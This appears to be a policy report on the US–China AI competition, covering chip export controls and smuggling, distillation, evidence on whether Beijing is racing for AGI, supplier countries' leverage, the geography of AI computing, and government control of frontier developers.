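| H200s or H100-equivalents | What the number represents | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 |
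|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Limit on rented access without a licence | 2 × 10^24 | 53 years |
| 10,000 | What several Chinese companies had received | 3 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| 100,000 | One company's American licence | 3 × 10^26 | 146 days |
| 600,000 | Chips reported in Hong Kong | 1.8 × 10^27 | 24 days |
| 660,000 | Smuggled by the end of 2025 (median) | 2 × 10^27 | 22 days |
| 1 million | Institute for Progress' maximum | 3 × 10^27 | 15 days |
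| 3 million | Council on Foreign Relations' scenario | 9 × 10^27 | 5 days |

The larger rows overstate what any one developer could do. A training run needs its chips in one place or closely linked, but smugglers sold chips in small lots to many buyers. Companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers and run experiments. The largest training runs have probably grown since 2025. If they have grown fourfold, to 2 × 10^27 operations, matching one in 90 days would take about 650,000 chips.

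The table still shows which decisions matter. Ten thousand chips help a company run its existing models but are too few to reach the frontier, while 100,000 in a single cluster would have come close a year earlier. The November threshold is far too low to allow serious training at any one site. The smuggled total roughly equaled what xAI had at the time.

### Ways round the controls

Epoch estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways. It counted chips that prosecutors or reporters say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each handles, which gave about 700,000. The agreement between these estimates is encouraging but not conclusive, because both depend on guesses about unobserved smuggling. For example, 100,000 known chips imply a total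 of 400,000 if investigators detect a quarter of smuggling, but only 125,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch's combined range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The largest case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several people, including a co-founder, of helping divert $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). In the Megaspeed case, reporters found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own checks located about 86,000. It has not been proven where the rest went. Trade records suggest such cases are not isolated. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion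 of those exports.

Renting computing abroad was mostly legal until November. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand to build Kimi K3. China's government rejected the allegation, and Moonshot has not answered it.

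Researchers have since reported numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. These patterns only partly support the American accusations, although The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* presents them as technical support. The patterns could show which chip a developer used but not where the chip was, and a Chinese company could lawfully have rented Blackwells in Malaysia.

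Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, gets round the chip controls without any chips changing hands. The American government accuses half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's AI unit, of doing it on an "industrial scale". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each described campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was querying their models. China's government calls the accusations unfounded. Distillation is a standard technique, and the two governments have not agreed on when it becomes improper.

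Chan takes the accusations seriously but doubts that copying explains China's progress. He argues that distillation improves a model only up to a point, and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. Distillation can shorten China's lag, but it is unlikely to put China in front because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

### Whether the controls have worked

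Supporters say that the controls have preserved the American lead by keeping China short of chips. Some of their best evidence is the price of smuggled chips, which Epoch reports can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Few buyers would pay that much if Nvidia's chips were easy to get or Huawei's were as good. Chinese companies hurt by a rule also say that the controls hold China back. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

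Without the controls, Chinese models might be even closer behind, so a lag of only months does not show that the controls have failed, as sceptics claim it does. Chan thinks Chinese developers stayed close through efficient design, smuggling, rented computing and distillation, among other things. If smuggling and renting explain much of their progress, that supports better enforcement at least as much as repeal, though tighter controls would achieve less to the extent that efficient design explains it.

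The most serious objection is that the controls pushed China into building its own industry. Chan testified that Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and that domestic makers had 41% in 2025. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase advanced production fivefold within two years, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though commercial use is probably years away. But market share is a poor measure of this effect, because the domestic makers' share would have risen as Nvidia sold less, even if they had produced no more chips. Beijing's plan to lead in semiconductors also dates from 2014. Its reluctance to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that it now wants to protect its own chipmakers regardless of what Washington allows, and it is hard to say whether it would have wanted this without the controls.

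Chan concludes that the controls slow Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. If he is right, the value of the controls depends on when AGI arrives. A chip shortage that lasts until 2030 matters a great deal if AGI comes in 2029, but if AGI comes in 2045, the Chinese chip industry that the shortage helped create may matter more.

Several observations could help show which of these views is right. If Huawei's output stays well above 1% of Nvidia's after its foreign memory runs out, and without more smuggling, China's chip industry is advancing faster than Epoch expects. A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be stronger evidence. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically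 plausible. Even a model that large could be worse than the best American ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. If they stopped doing so, the case for self-sufficiency would be much stronger.

The November rule is the closest thing to an experiment. Its 90-day period ends in mid-February 2027. If a model takes three months to train and a few more to release, the effects would first appear in the second half of that year. If the controls matter as much as their supporters believe, China's lag should then grow beyond six or seven months. If the lag doesn't grow even though the rented computing is gone, efficiency and domestic chips probably matter more. A longer lag would not by itself prove that the chip rule caused it, because American companies are also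 trying to block distillation and AI is speeding up their own research.

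## Establishing whether China is racing for AGI

A state is racing for AGI if its leaders believe AGI is within reach, want it before a rival has it, and sacrifice other goals to get it. China's supply of chips, power and engineers limits what it can do but does not show its leaders' intentions. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and China's leaders want to lead in AI, but the evidence published up to late 2026 suggests that the leaders are not racing for AGI.

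### How analysts infer a state's aim

Foreign analysts cannot watch the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, deliberate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that because China has nothing like congressional hearings, analysts have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and successive revisions of its rules. A piece of evidence helps show that China is racing only if it would be more likely to appear if China were racing than if it were not.

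Chinese leaders' speeches are easy to find, but it is also easy to read too much into them. In 2018 Xi told a Politburo study session that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. He might have said this whether he wanted AGI or better factories. Speeches can also be too reassuring. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic from April 2025, quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang as saying that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". He may have meant it or may have been trying to calm the Americans.

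Plans are stronger evidence, because officials' promotions can depend on carrying them out. But a long plan mentions nearly every technology, so a mention is weak evidence unless it comes with a target, a deadline or funding. Spending is harder to fake, but its purpose can be unclear, since a chip factory is as useful to an army or a phone maker as to an AGI laboratory. Company founders' statements are good evidence of what the founders want, or want investors to believe, but poor evidence of what the government wants.

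Chinese military officers write about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI would speed up reconnaissance, command and unmanned weapons. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, said the war between the United States and Iran showed AI's military importance, according to The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*. None of this requires AGI. Officers also publish ideas that their leaders never adopt, and a secret AGI programme would not appear in a journal.

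Nobody has publicly identified a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. This is some evidence that China is not racing, but its strength depends on how well China could hide such a programme. Suppose an analyst starts out 30% confident that China is racing, and thinks that visible signs of a central programme would appear 80% of the time if it were and 5% of the time if it were not. After finding no signs, the analyst should be about 8% confident (0.06/0.725). If signs would appear only 40% of the time when China is racing, the figure is 21%.

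### One Chinese term with two meanings

Much of the dispute is about the meaning of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). Chinese speakers use the phrase for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system, such as an ordinary chatbot, that does many kinds of task without necessarily matching a person at them.

The State Council used the phrase in its 2017 development plan, in a line promoting research on mathematical models and theory. Kyle Chan calls this a single passing mention in his newsletter, High Capacity. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* instead treats the plan as the start of a state effort to build AGI, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read it as an announcement that China intended to build AGI. If the phrase meant general-purpose AI, the plan supports neither Jamestown's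 reading nor CSET's.

The Politburo used the same phrase in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. ChinaTalk's believer takes this as a turn towards AGI, because everyone was talking about AGI at the time. The sceptic replies that party newspapers usually explain such announcements to officials. A couple of months later, a *People's Daily* article that referred to the meeting distinguished general-purpose AI from AI built for one job and described the former as still immature. The industry ministry then listed the term alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots in a funding round, for projects that aimed to build data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters about a hundred times as large. The officials who had to act on the Politburo's words apparently did not take them as an order to build human-level AI.

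The same argument arose over the five-year plan in a forum discussion titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*. One reply pointed out that the phrase taken to mean AGI had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and probably meant general-purpose AI. Another objected that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, which sets the state's main priorities. Being in a five-year plan makes the phrase more important, but doesn't settle what it means.

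CSET's publications show how hard it is to translate the Chinese phrase consistently. *China's Cognitive AI Research* translates it as "General Purpose AI", but *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* describes a public Chinese claim to be building AGI. Someone who read only the summary would get a much stronger impression of Chinese intentions.

An ambiguous phrase is weak evidence for either meaning, so it doesn't prove the sceptics right. "Strong AI" is a clearer term because it usually implies human-level intelligence. Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi on AI, used it in the *People's Daily* in February 2025, when he wrote that the world was moving "from weak AI to strong AI". If Xi or the State Council adopted the term, that would be more informative than another use of *tongyong*.

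### The case that China is not racing

In April 2026 Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, not to achieve AGI. The State Council's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 fits this description. According to Cowhig, it covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Officials are to bring AI into fields such as farming, medical diagnosis, elderly care and disaster response. Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the initiative or in Xi's remarks at a Politburo session on AI in 2025.

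Chan says the current five-year plan prioritises "embodied" AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, above all in semiconductors. He compares the chip effort to the Manhattan Project. Beijing is evidently willing to run a crash programme, and has chosen to run one for chips.

The money is also spread widely. ChinaTalk's sceptic says the "megaproject" attached to the 2017 plan spent only $300 million, on dozens of small research projects. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised a trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years, but this was for robots, new materials, biological manufacturing and low-flying aircraft as well as chips and computing centres. State banks also tend to prefer proven technologies to research that may never pay off.

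China's lack of giant AI clusters is harder to interpret, because a government that wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips would probably lack them too. The sceptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but its buyers scattered them among small sites and left many underused. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chip in 2026 is better evidence that China is not racing. A government that expected AGI within three years and meant to be first would probably have taken every chip it could get, unless it feared relying on a supply that Washington could cut off again.

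China's openness also suggests that it is not racing for AGI. Its companies have published the weights of many of their best models, which a country seeking a decisive lead would probably keep secret. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's licensing rules are weaker evidence. Baidu showed its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for permission to release it to the public. This suggests that Beijing will delay a product to maintain political control, but a company can keep training its next model while it waits.

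Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke go further in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). They report that most of Beijing's influential advisers see current methods as a step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also doubt that China's top leaders want AGI. In their view the real race is between American companies, which point to Chinese AGI when they lobby against regulation. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh putting it more strongly, saying that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

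There is little sign that Beijing is pursuing superintelligence to dominate the world, but its officials openly describe a contest over AI.

### The case that China is racing

Several Chinese companies say their goal is AGI. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying, "Our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was the company's "ultimate goal" and defined it as AI with more than 80% of human capabilities. He argued that AGI would create the largest industry in the world because wages make up half of the world's output.

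Z.ai has since made a more specific commitment. Its co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint. An intelligence explosion would require this ability. Tang also promised to spend heavily on safety and on understanding how AI makes decisions.

Not every Chinese company shares this aim. Baidu's Robin Li said that the best AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to reach it, and Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, 01.AI, backed away from building its own large models. The term is also fashionable. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. But the ambitions of Liang, Yang and Tang matter more than the term's popularity, because they run three of the country's leading AI laboratories.

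The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, argued that the Chinese state itself is racing for AGI. Its January 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, says that the United States and China are "openly competing for global leadership in AGI". SCSP conceded that American models were better but judged China better organised to pursue AGI, and named two national programmes that openly pursue it. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence does basic research and trains scientists. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence draws on psychology and neuroscience to build AGI that people can control.

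These institutes are good evidence that the Chinese state funds some AGI research, but the memo does not show that the funding is large or urgent. The memo also defines AGI loosely. SCSP treats AGI as the next general-purpose technology after electricity and computers, uses "intelligentization" as a synonym, and expected its next level to arrive in 2025. Putting AI in Chinese factories would be part of an AGI race under that definition, and much of the disagreement with Chan would be about what the term means.

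CSET researchers examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most concerned routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI. They concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. CSET also describes Chinese scholars as working under a mandate to gain a "first mover advantage". *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), also from CSET, reports that leading state-funded institutes are exploring other routes to AGI, including AI that learns through a body in the physical world.

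This research weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. An analyst who looks only for huge clusters training language models could miss an attempt to reach AGI by another route, and some of China's spending on robots may be part of such an attempt. But scientists everywhere study reasoning and common sense, so Chinese papers on these subjects would appear even if China were not racing. The papers are much better evidence of what scientists are working on than of how soon China's leaders expect results.

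The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, argues that Beijing is pursuing both AGI and applications. It says Beijing wants frontier breakthroughs for control over the technology, and wide adoption for economic and political support, and expects each to help the other. Several local governments had AGI initiatives from 2020, and Jamestown says AI Plus then turned AGI-linked goals into national targets. ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that the details of the local initiatives are mostly about health care, city management and self-driving cars. Still, Jamestown is right that an interest in applications doesn't rule out an interest in AGI. The dispute is about which one Beijing would favour if it had to choose.

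Official language became more competitive in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* paraphrased Chen's September article as calling AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. In Cowhig's translation, Chen wrote of global technological competition and of rivalry "among major powers". He named no country in that sentence, but probably had the United States chiefly in mind. He called for an application-oriented approach and, in the same sentence, for mobilising resources nationwide, which is the language China uses for its largest state projects.

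Beijing's actions that year are stronger evidence than Chen's writing. According to the *Journal*, the government reacted to Claude Mythos with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.ai said it had done so. China was therefore racing in 2026 to acquire at least one dangerous ability, finding software flaws, but an AI that can do this is far from AGI.

### Reading American aims into Chinese policy

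Many Americans who believe that AGI will be decisive this century assume that China's leaders believe the same. Intelligence analysts call this mistake mirror-imaging. One way to detect it is to apply the same tests to both countries. SCSP complained that the United States had no named national AGI programme. If having such a programme is the test, the United States was not racing, even though its companies were spending far more on AGI than anyone else. In a clip played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". But the US government has also loosened its chip controls, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently been racing either.

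American sceptics can make a similar mistake by assuming that Chinese officials who write about care for the elderly are too practical to want superintelligence, or that they keep quiet about AGI because they don't believe in it. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* observes that official Chinese statements on AGI are more cautious than the American debate, but that caution could reflect disbelief, uncertainty or a wish not to alarm Washington.

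Analysts also go wrong by treating China as one actor. Qian recommends asking what people mean by AGI, and whom they mean by China, before asking how seriously China takes it. Liang's ambitions, for example, are not the State Council's policy. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, he met Xi and Premier Li Qiang, but in its next annual report the government promised wider use of large models and did not mention a push for AGI.

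However, Chinese AI companies are not fully separate from the Communist Party. State-led funds invested in Z.ai in March 2025, and the response to Mythos shows that Beijing can direct private laboratories. It also controls which foreign chips they may import. The state could therefore take over an AGI project that a company began for commercial reasons. For now, some companies and state institutes are pursuing AGI, the security services want particular capabilities, and the top leadership has not visibly made AGI a priority.

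### Whether American racing could make China race

A simple calculation shows when American racing could push China into the race that Rendall and colleagues fear. Let p be the probability, in Beijing's eyes, that AGI will arrive within its planning period, q the probability that a crash programme would change who gets it first, and L the loss from coming second. A programme that costs C is worth starting if

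p × q × L > C

Suppose p is 10%, q is 20%, L is 100 and C is 5. Then pqL is 2, which is less than C, so Beijing should not race. An American crash programme might persuade Beijing that AGI was more likely (p = 30%) and that coming second would be twice as bad (L = 200). Then pqL would be 12, which is more than C, and Beijing should race. But if Beijing also thought that a shortage of chips cut q to 5%, pqL would be only 3, and it would do better to spend the money on copying American models, defending its networks or sabotaging the American programme.

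These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why American racing could push China to race too, or to do something else at least as unwelcome to Washington. Two precedents suggest that Beijing would respond. Chan testified that American restrictions led Beijing to prioritize self-sufficiency in chips, and Beijing responded to Mythos by demanding an equivalent. In both cases it was reacting to American actions, which harmed it more than American talk did.

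China could also start racing without American provocation. p would rise if Z.ai's project succeeded, or if Chinese officials became convinced that AI was rapidly speeding up AI research. Opinions can change quickly. Allen Zhu, a Chinese investor, had dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional", but a year later he said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. American restraint would therefore remove only one of China's possible reasons to race.

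### Signs that would show a change

ChinaTalk suggests watching for the government or major investors to both concentrate resources and change what they say in public, because either sign alone can be explained without a race for AGI.

| Observation | Why it would suggest a race | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The state pools several companies' chips in one cluster | Frontier training needs concentrated computing | A shared service for smaller companies |
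| Beijing admits every foreign chip it can get and sends most to one laboratory | It would be putting speed ahead of its own chipmakers | A trade deal |
| Xi or the State Council sets a date for AI that surpasses people | Officials would have a target to meet | A slogan, or an echo of Trump's "super intelligence" |
| The best models stop appearing with open weights | Secrecy protects a lead | Fear of misuse, or a need for revenue |
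| Leading researchers stop publishing and join a closed state project | The state would be giving up their other work | A military project with a narrower aim |

There are already some weak signs of whether China is racing. Z.ai's delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 looks more like caution than racing. In July 2026, after Xi gave his biggest speech on AI so far, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discussed whether his support for open models would last. The participants considered three futures for Chinese AI: unrestricted release, limited release of the kind Anthropic chose for Mythos, and full nationalisation. Nationalisation would be the clearest sign of a race, especially if the state then merged the laboratories.

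*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends tracking data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling and the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. It also cautions that Western observers have tended to overestimate China's progress. A large programme would be hard to hide. If it used as much power per unit of computing as Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would draw about 210 megawatts. That is more than the Huawei site draws, and Epoch AI was able to describe that site from outside. The programme's purpose would be easier to disguise, because the same building can serve Alibaba's customers or train an AGI. To tell the difference, an analyst would need to know who controls the machines and what they are running, which usually takes a human source or an intercepted message.

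## Checking whether only the United States and China count

Neither side of the supposed race makes everything it needs. American developers train their models on chips from Taiwan, and Huawei has relied on Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory. A country outside the two can affect the result if it passes at least one of three tests:

- **Build.** It could train a frontier model itself. That might take about 650,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, as well as engineers who know how to use them.
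- **Block.** It could stop or slow someone else's model by withholding something. The buyer must be unable to replace the missing item for longer than the lead at stake, which is currently six or seven months.
- **Obtain.** It could buy, copy or steal a model, and has enough chips to run it.

Almost every country passes a weak version of the last test, so the table covers only the other two.

| Country | Main asset | Build | Block |
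|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Makes almost every leading AI chip | No | Yes, within months |
| Netherlands | Only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | No | Yes, over years |
| South Korea | Memory chips | Not soon | Partly |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Capital, energy and sites for data centres | Only with American chips | No |
| France | Mistral | Well behind | No |
| Britain | Researchers and a testing institute | Not on its own | No |
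| India | Engineers and planned data centres | Not soon | No |
| Japan | Chipmaking materials and equipment | Not soon | Partly |

### What the supplier countries could withhold

A halt in Taiwan's chip production would have the quickest effect. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips lower, at 62%, but that category also includes processors for phones and ordinary computers, some of which Intel and Samsung make.

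The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth stopped, capacity would be 45% lower after six months than if it had continued (1 − 1/3.3^0.5), and 70% lower after a year. Developers could keep training on the chips they already had, so a halt would slow the next models without stopping work on the current ones.

It is less clear which country would lose more from a blockade of Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supply as the United States, but that figure covers the whole economy, including the factories that put chips into cars and appliances. American companies buy most of the AI chips TSMC makes, while China has already lost most of its legal access to them. A blockade could therefore damage China's economy more and still narrow the American lead in AI.

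Taiwan's government is unlikely to use this power against the United States, which it depends on for weapons. But a war or a Chinese blockade could cut off the supply of chips even if Taiwan's government wanted it to continue.

The Netherlands has a slower kind of leverage. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, note that the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, expects a shortage of these machines to be the main limit on AI computing, slowing its annual growth from about 2.2 times to 1.25 times by 2031. If ASML stopped selling, chipmakers would keep using the machines they had, so the effect would build over years. The Dutch government has so far used this leverage against China, largely at Washington's request. Using it against the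 United States would be harder because ASML's machines contain American parts, which puts them under American export rules.

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory for AI systems (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). Without foreign memory, Huawei's output is expected to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's, which is the best evidence that a third country's product can determine how much AI a great power can run. American chip designers are less exposed because they can also buy from Micron, an American company, but Micron could not quickly replace both Korean suppliers.

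Other countries can therefore affect the outcome, but the suppliers are not independent of the United States. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), the Netherlands and South Korea both belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Their leverage therefore mostly adds to that of the United States for now.

### Who else could build a frontier model

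Every model that has set a record on Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American, though one is also listed as British. Epoch lists Gemini 3 Pro, which led the index in late 2025, under both the United States and the United Kingdom because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain has people who can build a frontier model, but an American company employs them and owns the models they build.

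*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, counts 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China in 2024 and 13 from everywhere else, or 15% of the total. Yet those two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models, according to a dashboard by Poleg that uses Epoch's data. The two sources cover different sets of models, but together they suggest that developers elsewhere mostly build smaller ones.

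France's Mistral is the best-known of these developers. Its Large 4, released in October 2026, scored 38 on an index of general ability on which the leading model scored 58. Those points do not convert directly into months, but Epoch's scores for an earlier model give a rough idea of how far behind Mistral is. Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, 12 points below OpenAI's o3, which had come out three weeks earlier. At the usual American pace of 14 points a year, that gap was about ten months of progress. One mid-sized model is weak evidence, and the margin of error is wide.

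Mistral Medium 3 also scored below DeepSeek's R1, which had been free to download since January of that year. A government that pays for a national model may therefore get something worse than a free foreign one. It might still want the model to keep engineers in practice, or because it does not trust foreign software with secret work, but neither reason makes the country a contender for AGI.

The Gulf states, by contrast, have money and energy but few frontier researchers. Europe 2031 lists a planned 5-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates and three Saudi projects totalling 3.5 gigawatts. If it were as efficient as Colossus 2, the largest existing AI data centre, the Emirati site would hold the equivalent of about 6 million H100s, over nine times the number needed for the training run described above.

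Speed is part of the Gulf's appeal as a place to build data centres. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranked the United States and the UAE as the most competitive locations and found that the time it takes to get power matters more than its price. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At the same rate, delaying 5 gigawatts of capacity by a year would cost over $25 billion.

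However, the US government decides whether the chips can go to the Gulf, and the region is vulnerable to war. The Iran war stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks in 2026. Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but would probably not derail the worldwide build-up.

Neither India nor Japan has an AI developer near the frontier, though India plans large data centers, one of 3 gigawatts and two of 1 gigawatt each, and Japan supplies materials and machines that chipmakers need.

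### Where the computing is

Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first map of AI chips that customers can rent from large cloud companies. They divided countries into a "Compute North", which hosts chips suited to training models, a "Compute South", whose older chips are more useful for running them, and a "Compute Desert", which has no such chips. In October 2023 they checked 187 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) belonging to three American and three Chinese providers. They found AI chips in 101 regions across 30 countries, and 49 of those regions were in the United States and China. Eight American regions and one Dutch region offered Nvidia's H100, then the best chip available.

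The same researchers later added three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, of which 24 could support training. Brazil was the only such country in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

Counting cloud regions can make computing look more evenly spread than it is. The European Union had 27 regions in the later census, one more than the United States, but Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing at about 5%. Lehdonvirta and colleagues could not find out how many chips each region held, because providers keep the numbers secret, but the experts they interviewed generally expected American regions to have more. The maps also go out of date quickly. In 2023 the UAE had three cloud regions and no AI chips in any of them.

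The country that hosts a data centre may not control it. In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three things: how much AI computing a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies sell the chips. If sovereignty requires data centres that are both on a country's territory and domestically owned, only the United States, China and a few European countries in the census qualify. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* adds that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia gives Malaysia jobs and some legal authority over the building, but the US government can still give orders to the owner.

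### Buying, copying or stealing a model

Most countries will have to get frontier AI from someone else, and a seller can withdraw it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic said that the American government had ordered it to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards.

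Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that access began to return on 1 July. Foreign customers lost access to the two frontier models for 19 days but could still use Anthropic's older ones.

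Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, and running one is fairly cheap. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 20 chips could hold the parameters, and three standard eight-chip servers would leave some spare memory for running the model. At $25,000 a chip, those 24 chips would cost about $600,000, which nearly any government could afford. Few governments could afford to run 10,000 copies, which would take 240,000 chips and about $6 billion. The same arithmetic applies to stolen weights, so a country with skilled hackers and a few thousand chips could obtain a frontier model without having an AI industry.

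Being first would give a country much less than lasting dominance as long as developers publish open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones. The leader's exclusive advantage would be those few months, plus whatever it gains from having more chips to run its models on.

But this holds only if developers keep publishing their models, and they have good reasons to stop as models become more dangerous or more valuable. Open models may also lack the ability that matters most, as Kimi K3 did in the July cyber tests. And if AI greatly speeds up research, even a few months' delay could be a serious disadvantage. Open weights therefore do more to reduce the benefit of winning the race if AI advances gradually than if it takes off suddenly, which is the scenario that makes people want to race.

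Withholding technology can also make open models more popular. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that a Biden-era rule limiting chip sales to many countries would push them towards open-source AI, to which China contributes the most.

### Companies or states

The leading American companies are closer to one another in capability than to their Chinese competitors. Between 18 November and 11 December 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 154.0, 149.9 and 152.0 on Epoch's index. The 4-point spread equals about three and a half months of progress, and the margins of error overlap. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models at the time, scored 145.3, about seven and a half months behind Google's. Fear of China may help the American companies win political support, but even if Chinese development had stopped that winter, each would still have had a reason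 to hurry, because it had two close rivals at home.

These companies also control most of the computing power needed to build AGI. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use. Company managers normally decide what to train and when to release it, and no American official had to approve the decision to hold back Mythos Preview.

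Some people expect governments to take over AI development before AGI arrives. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave a decisive military technology to a start-up with poor security. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, considers a world in which frontier systems threaten the state's monopoly on violence and make their owners as powerful as any nation. A government that expected this soon would have strong reason to step in, and Anthropic's immediate compliance in June suggests that the American government has the legal means to do so.

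The opposing argument is that a government could not run what it seized. It employs few engineers who can train a frontier model, and the companies' own engineers could resign. Officials might also learn too late that AGI was close, since company staff see new models first. Legal challenges and reorganisation would take time, and the delay would matter most if progress were fast. The National reports that Anthropic refused to remove protections on its technology despite pressure, so a company can at least resist demands to change what it builds.

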